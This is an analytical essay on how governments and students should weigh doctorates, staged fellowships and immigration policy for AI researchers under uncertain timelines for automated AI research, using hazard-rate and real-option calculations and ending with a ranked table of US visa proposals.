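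People who replied objected that this did not show that timelines were unimportant. They argued that if forecast timelines had shortened, fewer people should do doctorates than before, and students should need to be a better fit to start one. The adviser did not think timelines changed the value of the options very much, and doubted that anyone should decide centrally how many people take each path.

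The table gives some support to both sides. Fit determines how much a doctorate would improve a student's work, and the timeline determines how much improvement is enough. A student whose work would become five times as valuable should enrol in every case, and one whose work would improve by a fifth should never enrol. For students in between, the answer depends on the timeline, but that group is large only if automation removes most of a researcher's value. If people with and without doctorates both kept 30 per cent of their value, the improvement needed would be about 1.7 times in the fast and middle cases and 1.5 times in the slow case, before counting any research done as a student. The adviser's claim therefore holds only if researchers keep substantial value after automation or fit differs very widely between students.

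### Better work later

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan (2024) argue in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a doctorate could greatly improve the work of research leads, who choose what to investigate and decide what to do with the results. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell within a week whether it is promising. A student who gets such judgements every week learns to choose problems far faster than somebody working alone. They recommend that people who want to be research engineers instead take a job on a strong team, where they will learn to execute ideas faster.

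Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a research lead takes about five years. They consider the path unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years and much stronger if it is ten years away, since that would leave five years of useful work. A reader objected that AI expected "within ten years" could arrive in the second year as easily as the ninth, and that the doctorate would be wasted if it came early.

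The reader was right about the risk, but a constant hazard rate improves the case for the doctorate. If the median is ten years away, there is a 29 per cent chance that AI arrives during a five-year doctorate, but also a good chance that it arrives long after year ten. Ignoring discounting and departures, the student can expect 14.4 years of work by starting now or 10.2 years after the doctorate, so the doctorate has to make the work 1.4 times as valuable. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, the doctorate would have to make the work twice as valuable. Another reader thought tripling the quality of somebody's research was plausible, because a few researchers achieve far more than the rest.

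Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, makes a more general version of the argument in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He estimates that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value because AI could come first. That loss matters little if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternative. His range corresponds to hazard rates of about 4.5 to 14 per cent a year. In the fast case the loss would be 63 per cent, and a tenfold improvement would still easily outweigh it. Ord also warns that people avoid long projects partly because they dread feeling foolish if AI makes the work obsolete. Starting a doctorate can be a sound decision even if the doctorate turns out to be wasted.

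Todd applies the same reasoning to career stage in an interview published by 80,000 Hours. A new graduate can do little if AI research is automated within two or three years, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. So a student may do better to bet that automation will come in the early 2030s and accept the risk of being too late. Someone already established gains less from preparing and can concentrate on the next few years.

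These arguments depend on the size of the improvement. A tenfold difference between a senior official and a new graduate is believable, but a doctorate should be compared with what the same student would have learned in six years of work. Nobody has measured that difference reliably. People with doctorates may do better research partly because universities admitted the strongest applicants.

### The case for starting work now

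The argument behind the current mood is narrower than it looks, though *Policy career planning in the age of imminent superintelligence* would seem to fit that mood.

 

That essay, published in August 2026, argues that AI will probably be able to automate all of AI research in around four years, and possibly in one. It compares the coming period to March 2020, when a few well-placed people who reacted quickly mattered more than many with better credentials. It says a six-year doctorate "seems insane" if the next one to four years determine most of what a career can achieve. It also says that motivated newcomers have become leading experts on narrow policy questions within 12 months.

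The date alone does not justify this conclusion. The essay puts the chance of full automation becoming possible within a year at about 10 per cent, which would match the middle case if the rate stayed constant. The argument also requires that work done before automation matter far more if automation comes soon. Suppose the fast and slow cases are equally likely, and a year of work is worth five times as much in the fast case. The improvement needed from a doctorate then rises from 1.9 to 2.7 times, not counting research done during it. Some students would still improve that much. The argument is strongest for policy work, where newcomers can catch up quickly, and weaker for research that takes years to learn.

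*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctorate in AI safety, relies much less on timelines. It argues that most academic papers change nothing, and that universities lack the computing power and access to unpublished models that important experiments require. People inside companies also hear sooner which problems are urgent. Machine learning employers care more about good work than degrees, and neither Google's nor Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, is led by someone with a graduate degree.

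If those claims are right, a doctorate improves a student's work very little and the student's research is also worth little, so the doctorate is the worse choice even in the slow case. But the evidence is mainly one person's experience and a few successful exceptions. According to the essay itself, a doctorate can build research judgement and may be the best choice for somebody who cannot get a job at a good organisation. The work that person could do now is worth less, so a doctorate doesn't have to improve their later work as much to be worthwhile.

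The job a student would take instead may also be at risk sooner. An automated coder would threaten a programming job before an automated AI researcher threatened a research post. If the programming job faces the fast case's hazard rate and the research post faces the middle case's, the research has to be worth only 1.5 times as much a year as the programming for the investment to pay. If both face the middle rate, it has to be worth 2.5 times as much.

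### Jad Tarifi's advice

The best-known advice against doctorates comes from Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team and has a PhD in AI. "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD", he said in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*). According to Entrepreneur, he predicts that most of AI's problems will be solved within the five to seven years a doctorate takes. He suggests skipping the degree or choosing a newer specialism such as AI for biology, unless you are obsessed with your field.

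Tarifi's advice makes sense only if the hazard rate is very high. A 90 per cent chance of automation within six years requires a rate of about 38 per cent a year. Some insiders' forecasts are close to that. Jack Clark of Anthropic, whom Qureshi cites, gave a 60 per cent chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028, which implies about 35 per cent a year from when Todd cited it in May 2026. The advice also depends on research training losing nearly all its value after automation, research done as a student having little value, and the alternative career keeping more of its value. Tarifi expects medicine and law to suffer too, so it isn't clear which career would be safe for a student who follows his advice. His exception for biology makes more sense, because researchers outside AI should keep more of their value.

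Ada Palmer takes the opposite view in an article that Stark (2025) recommends to Harvard students in *There Has Never Been a Better Time to Start a Ph.D*. She argues that doctoral students learn how to find reliable information, when to distrust data and where a field's knowledge ends. Her argument implies a high retained value and fits the theory that checking becomes scarce. It holds only if people remain better than AI at those things, or at least if employers keep paying people to do them.

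*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that a student can leave if timelines shorten or a better job appears. Fore reports that one computer science student at the University of Chicago left for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. All the arguments above treat enrolment as a commitment to finish, but the freedom to leave makes starting less risky than the table implies.

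### Why a government may reach a different answer

A student can be right to turn down a doctorate that a government is right to fund, because they put different values into the same formula, including for v. The student's v covers pay, satisfaction and perhaps influence, while the government's covers taxes and the benefits to colleagues and companies. If these wider benefits are large, the country may gain from a doctorate that leaves the student worse off. Higher stipends could then persuade more students to enrol.

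Departures also count differently for the student, because a graduate who moves to Toronto is a loss to the United States but may be happier and better paid. If the student's calculation leaves out that loss, the doctorate in the middle case is worth 3.5v to the student, compared with 2.7v to the government. But a student who has to borrow, or who wants to start a family soon, may discount the future at 7 per cent instead of 3, which reduces the student's figure to 2.1v.

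A government that funds a thousand doctorates can expect the effects of bad supervisors and poorly chosen topics to average out, but automation would reduce the value of all thousand at about the same time. The adviser's point about fit is therefore good advice for a student, while the objection about the right number of doctorates matters more to a government. An official deciding between 800 and 1,000 places cannot know how well each student will fit, but can estimate how a shorter timeline changes the value of the last 200.

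In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that uncertainty about dates matters even more for collective action than for individual choices. He wants somebody working on each plausible timeframe, but he does not think each person has to prepare for all of them. A student can reasonably bet six years on slow progress, though it would be unreasonable for a government to make the same bet with all its programmes.

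Governments and students can also misjudge v in different ways. Students who choose a field because it pays well today may graduate together into a crowded market, which economists call a cobweb. Education planners can instead make the mistake Peterson describes by expanding courses in skills that AI first makes easier to teach and later replaces.

For foreign students, a doctorate is also a way to enter the country and stay for years. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* lists visa difficulties among the good reasons to enrol, since a doctoral post offers stable employment when other jobs are closed to them. A student from Hyderabad might sensibly accept a place even if she expects AI to take over research before she graduates. By then she could have six years of American contacts and a chance at a job outside research. A government's estimate of research output would include neither of these benefits.

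## When to wait, commit or invest in stages

The calculations so far compare funding a doctorate now with never funding it. Most funders could also wait a year or two to see how AI develops. Students can apply later, and a legislature can postpone a bill until its next session. Any researchers would then start work later, but the delay might prevent an expensive mistake.

### Why waiting can pay

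Economists call this kind of choice a real option, by analogy with the financial option, which lets its holder buy a share at a set price but doesn't oblige them to. The standard textbook is *Investment under Uncertainty*, by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994). *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains the main idea with an imaginary factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances.

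At 10 per cent interest the factory is worth $1,100, so a firm that builds today can expect a profit of $300. A firm that waits a year can see whether the price has gone up and build only if it has. Half the time it will build nothing, but its expected profit in today's money is $386, so being able to decide later is worth $86.

This works because the firm cannot get its $800 back and will still be able to build next year. It would do better to build now if the choice were now or never, or if the factory cost less than $642. Below that price, waiting would lose the firm more in sales than it saved by avoiding a bad investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* gives the general rule that a firm should invest only when delay costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

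The value of waiting can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), McDonald and Siegel found that under reasonable assumptions a firm might do best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its costs. Firms do seem to hold back when the future is unclear. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that American manufacturers invested less when they faced more uncertainty.

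Money spent on training is hard to recover, and Pindyck mentions hiring and training workers as partly irreversible investments. News about AI is also arriving quickly. Both facts favour waiting, but the case is weaker for a doctorate, which takes six years, than for the factory in Pindyck's example, which opens the day the firm pays for it.

### How a long lag changes the argument

*Investment Lags* (1996), by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange, studies projects that take years to complete. A firm that waits for prices to rise before starting a six-year project earns nothing from the first six years of high prices. A firm that started early can sell at those prices, and if prices have fallen instead, it can abandon the project and lose only what it has spent. Greater uncertainty makes very high and very low prices more likely. The early firm gains more from the high ones than it loses from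 the low ones, so uncertainty can become a reason to start sooner.

Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, got a similar result for an electricity company that pays for idle capacity and pays a penalty when it cannot meet demand. If a plant took one year to build, more uncertainty made the company wait longer and then build a bigger plant. If it took eight years, uncertainty mattered much less, and with plausible numbers it made the company build a slightly smaller plant slightly earlier.

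The company in this model bases each decision on its working plants plus those under construction. Similarly, a government should count both working researchers and those still in training. If universities stopped admitting doctoral students in 2027, students already enrolled would keep graduating until about 2032, and employers would notice the gap only after that.

Maoz (2008) later qualified this result in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finding that with a long lag, uncertainty encourages investment only up to a point and then discourages it. A longer lag raises that point, but uncertainty about AI is so large that it may well be past it.

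Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, models investors who don't know the odds and plan for the worst plausible ones. In her model, this caution makes them invest earlier if the project pays a lump sum at once, because investing ends the uncertainty. If there is a long lag between investment and payoff, they remain exposed to uncertainty after investing, and enough caution makes them invest later. Nobody knows the true odds for automated AI research either, so a very cautious funder has some reason to wait even when the lag is long.

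For doctorates, the decision to wait depends heavily on how much harm a shortage of researchers would do. The electricity company builds early because it would otherwise face years of unmet demand. The formula for a doctorate includes no such penalty, because it sets the value of each researcher's work at v a year however few researchers there are. If a shortage would be serious, the example below therefore favours waiting too much.

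### A doctorate that costs 4v

Suppose a doctorate costs 4v, or four years of a researcher's value. The Energy Department's fellowship costs about $1 million a student, which would make v $250,000. Suppose also that the fast and slow cases are equally likely, and that the funder will know in two years which is true. Using the earlier values with nothing retained, the doctorate is worth 0.89v in the fast case and 7.73v in the slow one.

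| Choice | Calculation | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | ½ × (0.89v + 7.73v) − 4v | 0.3v |
| Start now, pay a third, stop if the fast case holds | ½ × (7.73v − 2.67v) − 1.33v | 1.2v |
| Wait two years, start only if the slow case holds | ½ × 0.887 × (7.73v − 4v) | 1.7v |

The factor of 0.887 allows for two years of discounting at 3 per cent and for the small chance that automation arrives during those years even in the slow case. All costs are in today's money.

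Waiting is best if the same candidate, or an equally good one, will still be available. If that is uncertain, the 1.7v must be multiplied by the probability that one of them will be. Starting now with the right to stop is better if that probability is below about 72 per cent. A candidate with a 15 per cent chance each year of taking another option is at that threshold.

In the fast case, a student who has finished two years has about 1.5v of expected research value ahead, but completing the degree would cost the funder another 2.8v in that year's money, so stopping is right. If costs are spread evenly over six years, paying for the rest of the degree becomes worthwhile from about halfway through, even in the fast case. For the right to stop to be useful, the funder has to review the student's funding within the first three years.

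The ranking depends on several simplifications. If researchers retain 30 per cent of their value, the doctorate is worth 5.1v even in the fast case, which is more than it costs. Learning more about the two cases would then not change the funder's decision, so waiting only delays the benefits. Committing now nets 3.5v, compared with 3.0v for waiting. Even if researchers retain none of their value, a doctorate that costs less than about 1.6v is worth starting now rather than in two years. If v were $250,000, the NSF pilot would fall well below that threshold at under $190,000 a student, at least before counting what universities and companies add.

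### What two years would reveal

The example's least realistic assumption is that two years will settle the matter. If automation has not arrived by then, that alone lowers the probability of the fast case only from 50 to 42 per cent. Forecasters will have other evidence too, but their answer could change again soon afterwards, as the AI Futures group's revisions show. Sarma and colleagues warn against waiting for experts to agree, because the disagreement may last until events settle it.

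The next table shows how much the quality of the news matters. It also assumes that a funder who has started can stop paying if automation arrives early in the slow case. This option raises the value of starting with a review from 1.2v to 1.3v and the availability threshold from 72 to 77 per cent.

| What the funder learns in two years | Commit now | Start now, then review | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
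| Which case is true | 0.3v | 1.3v | 1.7v |
| A signal that is right three times in four | 0.3v | 0.8v | 1.0v |
| Only whether automation has arrived | 0.3v | 0.8v | 0.7v |

If the signal is often wrong, waiting has only a small advantage, and a one-in-five chance of losing the candidate removes it. If the funder learns nothing except whether automation has arrived, starting now is better even if the candidate is certain to wait. I think the middle row is closest to what a funder should expect by the end of 2028, but nobody has measured how well two years of AI news predicts the following ten.

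### What is lost while waiting

Stokey's *Wait-and-see* (2016) describes firms that stop investing when they expect a change in tax policy but don't know what it will be. They lose little by waiting because they can return to the same projects once the government announces the change. Delaying immigration investments is riskier, because a researcher who has meanwhile accepted a job in Toronto, bought a flat and put two children in school is much harder to recruit.

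The risk of waiting is greatest when the investment is in a particular person. If Congress takes two years to decide whether to offer more green cards to AI researchers, some of the best candidates will have left, because they have the most offers. The risk is lower for doctoral places because new graduates apply every year. A student who would have started in 2027 may go elsewhere, but someone just as able will probably apply in 2029. Waiting is therefore easier to defend under the 72 per cent test for new doctoral places than for retaining people who already do research.

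That advantage depends on the department surviving the delay. Supervisors who cannot recruit students may move to industry, and a university that closes a programme has to find staff and get approval before reopening it. If rebuilding added two years to the lag, the value of waiting in the example would fall from 1.7v to 1.1v, slightly less than the value of starting now with the right to stop.

A shortage would have a similar effect. In the slow case, a funder who waits misses the research that a student who started now would do in the seventh and eighth years from now, after graduating. If a shortage doubled the value of research in those two years, starting now, with the right to stop, would be worth 1.8v and would beat waiting even with no risk of losing the candidate.

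A funder can avoid some of these losses by starting small. With money for 100 places, it could admit 20 fully funded students now and hold back the other 80 places until 2029. If the small class is enough to keep the supervisors, the average value is about 1.4v a place, more than the funder would get by admitting all 100 with a right to stop. It also doesn't have to end any student's funding halfway through a degree.

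### Education as an option

A student who starts a course can usually leave it. James Heckman, Lance Lochner and Petra Todd have argued that estimates of the return to schooling should account for this, because finishing one stage gives a student the choice of whether to begin the next. Stange estimated in *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment* that being able to decide about each stage after learning more accounts for 14 per cent of the value of the opportunity to attend college for the average American high-school graduate. It is worth most to students of moderate aptitude, who have the most reason to doubt whether to continue.

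Stange's students can learn about their own ability and tastes only by enrolling. Anyone can follow AI progress from outside a university, but a student who waits two years for better forecasts will know no more about whether research suits them. So the case for starting with the freedom to leave is stronger for a student than for a funder, who can observe many students at once. Stange's 14 per cent is for undergraduates, though, and may not apply to a doctorate in AI.

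*The Option Value of Human Capital* adds that graduates can take jobs that do not require their degree, which limits their losses if the degree turns out badly. This protects AI researchers less, because their usual fallback is programming, which is at risk from the same AI systems. The option is worth most to students whose other possible careers do not share that risk.

### Who holds the option on residence

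A temporary visa lets the state decide again every few years whether the holder can stay. If AI takes over research in 2031, a government that has issued only temporary visas can stop renewing them. A government that grants permanent residence hands most of that choice to the migrant.

Migrants also face decisions that are hard to reverse. People who may have to leave in three years have less reason to buy a home, start a company, or turn down an offer from another country. If the uncertainty of temporary status raises the yearly rate at which researchers leave from 2 to 5 per cent, keeping a working researcher is worth 3.6v instead of 4.0v in the fast case, and 9.1v instead of 12.5v in the slow case. The state therefore loses more value by keeping its flexibility if AI progress is slow, when it turns out not to need it.

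The state's flexibility to send researchers home is also worth little unless the state would gain from using it. Someone whose research job disappears in 2031 may find other work and keep paying taxes, so sending them home would often make the country poorer. The 60-day limit for H-1B workers who lose their jobs can force them to leave without anyone deciding that this is a good idea, even if they would be useful in another field. For established researchers, I think the state's option is usually worth less than the commitment it discourages. This argument is weaker for people starting their training, because neither they nor the state yet knows how well they will do.

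### Designs that stage the commitment

Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* models projects that earn nothing until they are complete, but whose rate of spending the investor can change as news arrives. A doctorate is similar. Standard calculations can misjudge such projects because they treat the spending as fixed. Funders and governments can build this flexibility into training and immigration in several ways, each with weaknesses.

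The student can leave with a master's degree after about two years, in time for the review in the example. Academic two-year colleges play a similar role in *Option Value and Transitions in a Model of Postsecondary Education*, as a cheap first step towards a harder degree. In the model, a large share of the return to post-school education comes from the freedom to move up, move down or leave. But abolishing those colleges would cut total enrolment by only 6 per cent, although they take nearly 40 per cent as many new students as four-year colleges do. This suggests that most of their students would enrol anyway, so the option to leave with a master's may do more to limit losses than to attract new students.

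The exit can also hurt the university. Students with the best job offers may leave first, and a supervisor who has spent two years training someone loses the most productive part of the degree. Supervisors may therefore discourage students from leaving. These departures may not matter for the country, because a student who leaves for an American AI company still does useful work.

**A shorter doctorate** reduces the lag in every case and does not require anyone to decide when to stop. But universities might cut the wrong part. If they keep the programming and drop the year in which students choose and abandon their own problems, graduates will arrive sooner but with less of the judgement that might keep its value after automation. Calling a doctorate "four-year" also saves no time if students still take six years to finish.

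With a renewable fellowship, a funder can promise two years and decide later about the rest. But able students have other offers and may refuse a place that could lose its funding halfway through. Foreign students could also lose their visa, because they usually have to stay enrolled to keep it. The funder could reduce the problem by promising compensation. In the example, paying 0.4v to each student whose funding it stops would cost 0.2v on average and still leave the fellowship worth 1.0v, much more than committing now. If v is $250,000, each of those students would get $100,000.

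Officials may renew every fellowship because they don't want to end a student's degree, which would make the right to stop worthless. They may also cut fellowships for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress can already stop the Energy Department's fellowship by withholding later funds, but it doesn't have to base that decision on evidence about automation. Students bear the risk of a staged programme, and the country may gain little from it.

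**Conditional residence.** The United States gives two-year conditional residence to some investors and to many people who have recently married citizens. Both groups must later apply to have the conditions removed. Congress could do the same for researchers. Requiring them to keep working in AI research would be a mistake, since those displaced by automation would then have to leave the country. Requiring only that they live and work or study in the country would avoid this. They would still have to file a second application, and delays at USCIS could bring back the uncertainty that residence is meant to end. Britain's Global Talent visa, with its three-year path to settlement, is a milder version.

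### Deciding what would change the plan

The right to stop or expand an investment is useful only if somebody reviews the evidence in time. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching five things: how well AI reasons about unfamiliar problems, how much AI research it does, its measurable effect on productivity, spending on computing power, and capabilities that affect national security. The automation of AI research matters most for decisions about researchers. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking both the share of tasks that AI does and its contribution to new research directions. Contributing to new directions is closer to the work a doctorate prepares people for.

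They also advise against letting any of these indicators trigger a policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, disagree about what it means when AI crosses it, and may need a different response from the one they planned.

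In early 2026 the study listed FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, among the tests on which AI was still well below experts. By September, Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, considered the hardest tier of problems saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). An agency that had agreed to close its doctoral programmes when AI mastered FrontierMath would have had to close them that autumn, while people were still directing AI research.

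The same study does recommend concrete triggers, including the two described earlier. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review without settling the decision. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a funder should set its own before it admits the first class.

| Evidence | Assumption to review | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI leads, checked by outsiders | Hazard rate | Above half at two or more companies |
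| AI's answers to the questions of unpublished research papers | Hazard rate | The papers' authors would accept most of them |
| Hiring and starting pay of new AI PhDs | Retained value | Either falls by a fifth |
| Researchers who refuse offers or leave the country | Availability of candidates | Losses above 15 per cent a year |
| Supervisors who leave and are not replaced | Cost of restarting | Too few remain to teach a full class |

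AI companies have the best data on how much of their research is automated, but Sarma and colleagues note that competition and fear of regulation may make the companies reluctant to share it. A funder that relies on company announcements should expect some figures to be flattering and others to be missing. Hiring and pay are easier to verify but change later. They can also fall for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a drop in investment, so reviewers have to check why they changed.

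Universities admit doctoral students once a year, so the natural time for a review is in the months before admission. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s, so somebody should collect the data more often and be able to call an early review. An early review could lead to a smaller next class without cutting funding for students who have already started.

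Reviews should also be able to increase spending, because a funder that reviews only bad news will tend to stop programmes and never restart them. If AI's share of research stops growing for two years while companies keep hiring new PhDs, the slow case becomes more likely and the funder should release the places it held back. Sarma and colleagues favour steady support for talent whatever the timeline, partly because stopping and restarting is expensive.

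## Dividing talent spending between fast and slow AI scenarios

How much a country should spend on researchers depends partly on how its other investments would do if AI advanced slowly. Countries also invest in data centres, chips and power stations, and much of that money pays off best if AI advances quickly.

### Talent as a hedge

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country puts all its money into computing, which returns $3 for every dollar in the fast case and 50 cents in the slow case. Training researchers returns 70 cents in the fast case and $1.50 in the slow one. If the country moves a tenth of its money into training, its total return falls by 8 per cent in the fast case and rises by 20 per cent in the slow case. With even odds, this hedge slightly lowers the country's average return. It is still worthwhile if an extra dollar would matter enough more in the slow case, when tax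 receipts and pension funds would also be weaker.

The earlier estimates fit this pattern, since a doctorate is worth more in the slow case than in the fast one. The hedge could still fail if demand for AI collapsed, because data centres would lose value and AI companies would also dismiss researchers. People who could move into chip design or drug discovery would protect the country better than people trained only to improve language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes another possibility, in which AI gets rapidly better at AI research without improving as much at the work customers pay for. Researchers could then lose their jobs while data centres earned disappointing returns.

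### When people and computing gain value together

The main objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If more chips make each researcher more productive, spending on chips and spending on researchers seem to pay off in the same scenarios.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute between computing and researchers. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company increases its computing per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing. If σ is zero, a company needs the two in fixed proportions, and if σ is above 1, it can replace one with the other fairly easily. Their data contain only 27 observations, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

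The simpler version of Whitfill and Wu's model gave an elasticity of 2.58, while the version that allowed for larger AI models gave an estimate indistinguishable from zero. In such a model, 1 per cent more computing raises the value of an extra researcher by s ÷ σ per cent, where s is computing's share of research costs and σ is the elasticity. If that share is a half, the increase is about 0.2 per cent when σ is 2.58 and 2.5 per cent when σ is 0.2. Extra computing makes researchers more valuable either way, but the size of the gain is very uncertain, partly because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models.

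They also assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025. Their theory also covers the case where AI could do a researcher's whole job. The supply of research labour would then be the number of people plus the number of AI copies the available chips could run. Human researchers would still become more valuable as more chips were used for experiments, but they would have to compete for jobs with the AI researchers running on other chips.

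The change would probably be gradual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, and the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. While that share is large, cheap computing speeds up the other tasks and makes people the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also expect people to be the bottleneck if AI agents lack the "taste" to choose good research problems. The strength of the hedge therefore depends mainly on how fast the human share shrinks in the fast scenario.

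AI progress still seems to need more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it could keep accelerating without them only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, though they think it is rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that such estimates are uncertain because computing and software improved together in the past, so some gains that seem to come from researchers' ideas may have come from more computing power.

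Training more researchers can protect a country against decades of slow AI progress, because researchers would then have long careers. It will not protect against one bad year for data centres if people and computing gain value together until AI takes over research. If some human work remained essential even with fast AI progress, talent would be valuable in both scenarios, which would make it an even better investment but a poor hedge.

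### What RAND's argument leaves open

In a study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on AI timelines. They call a policy robust if it is useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only under a particular forecast, such as strict near-term safety rules if AI will arrive soon, or waiting to see how AI affects jobs if there will be time to react.

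One argument for continuing to support talent whatever the timeline is that stopping and restarting that support is costly. Past swings in science funding also make it plausible that a government that did this whenever forecasts changed could fall behind steadier competitors.

This is a good argument against sudden cuts, but it doesn't establish how much to spend. A country could consistently fund ten doctorates a year or ten thousand. The argument also doesn't favour any particular lag between spending and results, since a government could steadily support mathematics for eight-year-olds or quick visas for professors. Even if total spending stayed steady, moving money from doctorates to recruitment would still subject universities to stop-start funding.

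Being useful in every scenario is also too weak a test for talent spending. A doctorate that costs as much as a researcher's work is worth over four years returns something in the fast case, but less than a quarter of its cost if nothing is retained. Sarma and colleagues discuss the argument that being unprepared for AI is worse than preparing too early, and warn that, taken to extremes, it could justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. The claim that a country can always use more talent has the same weakness.

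The argument works best for the small number of experts a government needs to evaluate AI. Officials can hire these experts within months. The experts would be useful in every scenario and could help decide when to change the rest of the budget.

### Should the fast case count for more?

So far a year of research has counted equally in every case. Many people who work on AI safety think it should count for more if AI arrives soon. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney lists the usual reasons: fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, the companies and governments involved are easier to predict, and it is easier to switch to a long-term plan later than to speed one up. He tentatively suggests acting as if AI will arrive at the 30th percentile of one's forecast. In the middle case that is about three and a half years away, too soon for someone starting a doctorate now to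 finish it.

Delaney's point about switching is weaker for training, as he partly acknowledges. Some long-term plans need years of sequential work that cannot be rushed at the end. A country that discovers in 2032 that AI is progressing slowly can start funding doctorates, but those students will not graduate until 2038.

An essay in the newsletter Multiplier shows how much the weighting of early work matters. It compares taking a policy job now with first doing a two-year master's degree that would make later work 40 per cent more effective until 2036. Under one forecast it uses, 15 per cent of the important decisions about AI will come before 2029 and 45 per cent between 2029 and 2036. Starting work now then scores 15 + 45 = 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. If work before 2029 counts three times as much, the job scores 90 and the degree still scores 63. The two options tie when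 early work counts 1.2 times as much. The essay's threefold weight is a rough adaptation of an internal survey on a slightly different question.

The opposite argument is that long-term investments can grow. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor point out that if fully automated AI research arrives in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, new researchers will have had time to train others and funders to find more good projects. They conclude, roughly, that to reduce the risk of AI taking over, people who can do the work now should concentrate on the early end of a two-to-ten-year range and funders on the later end. Outreach to school and university students looks much less valuable if AI research is automated by 2027.

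A government can change a visa rule soon, but it also funds doctorates, and it cannot usefully spend billions on training within two years. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord recommends that governments do more to prepare for early AI, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety neglect projects that take five years or more. His advice to an education ministry might therefore differ from his advice to an AI safety charity.

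These arguments are mostly about preventing catastrophe, so they could justify weighting the fast case heavily for a programme in AI safety or security. For research in general, a weight of three would be justified only if early work were unusually useful, which nobody has shown.

### Sorting the proposals

The IFP list of March 2025 contains eleven recommendations, most of which agencies could carry out without Congress. *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (Neufeld, 2025) proposes larger changes. Neufeld would remove the limit on green cards for people with STEM doctorates and for workers earning more than about $200,000. He would also test a points system and send government scouts to find promising scientists abroad. He directs immigration policy at IFP, so his support for similar ideas is not independent.

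In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, recommended in *The Talent Competition* that foreigners who earn STEM doctorates at American universities get green cards if they have a related job offer and pass security vetting. These green cards would not count towards the annual limit. The commission also called for doubling the number of employment-based green cards and for a second National Defense Education Act to fund schools, students and retraining.

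The table starts with the proposals that would produce research soonest. The lags include the time needed to change the rules, and the payoffs are judgements about how much extra research each proposal would produce in total. "Cost" covers only public money, and several cheap proposals would also need a great deal of political effort.

| Proposal | Lag | Cost | How easily reversed | Fast case | Slow case |
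|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let O-1A holders plan to stay permanently and let their spouses work | 1 year | Low | Easily | Moderate | Moderate |
| Renew visas inside the country | 1 year | Low | Easily | Small | Small |
| Faster decisions for foreign entrepreneurs, AI to help process visas | 1 to 2 years | Low | Easily | Small | Small |
| Clearer export-control rules for immigrant inventors | 1 to 2 years | Low | Easily | Small | Moderate |
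| Defense Department recruitment, including unused H-1B2 research visas | 1 to 2 years | Moderate | Before people move | Moderate | Moderate |
| Add AI jobs to the shortage list, simpler certification for AI employers | 2 to 3 years | Low | For new applicants | Small | Moderate |
| Reissue 300,000 unused green cards | 2 to 4 years | Low | Not once issued | Moderate | Large |
| Green cards outside the limit for STEM doctorates and high earners | 3 years for existing graduates, 8 for new students | Low | Not once issued | Small | Large |
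| Points-based pilot | 3 to 4 years | Moderate | Pilot can end, cards remain | Small | Moderate |
| Scouting winners of science olympiads | About 10 years | Moderate | Easily | Almost none | Moderate |
| Second National Defense Education Act | 6 to 20 years | High | With difficulty | Almost none | Large |

If the fast scenario seems likely, the O-1A changes should come first, because they help established researchers and need no new green cards. Defense Department recruitment could also help quickly, but on a small scale. There are 100 H-1B2 visas for people on certain defense research projects, and IFP says the department uses about 30. If the slow scenario seems likely, green cards exempt from the limit are the best option, because they would keep more people than any of the small visa changes and cost far less than a national education act.

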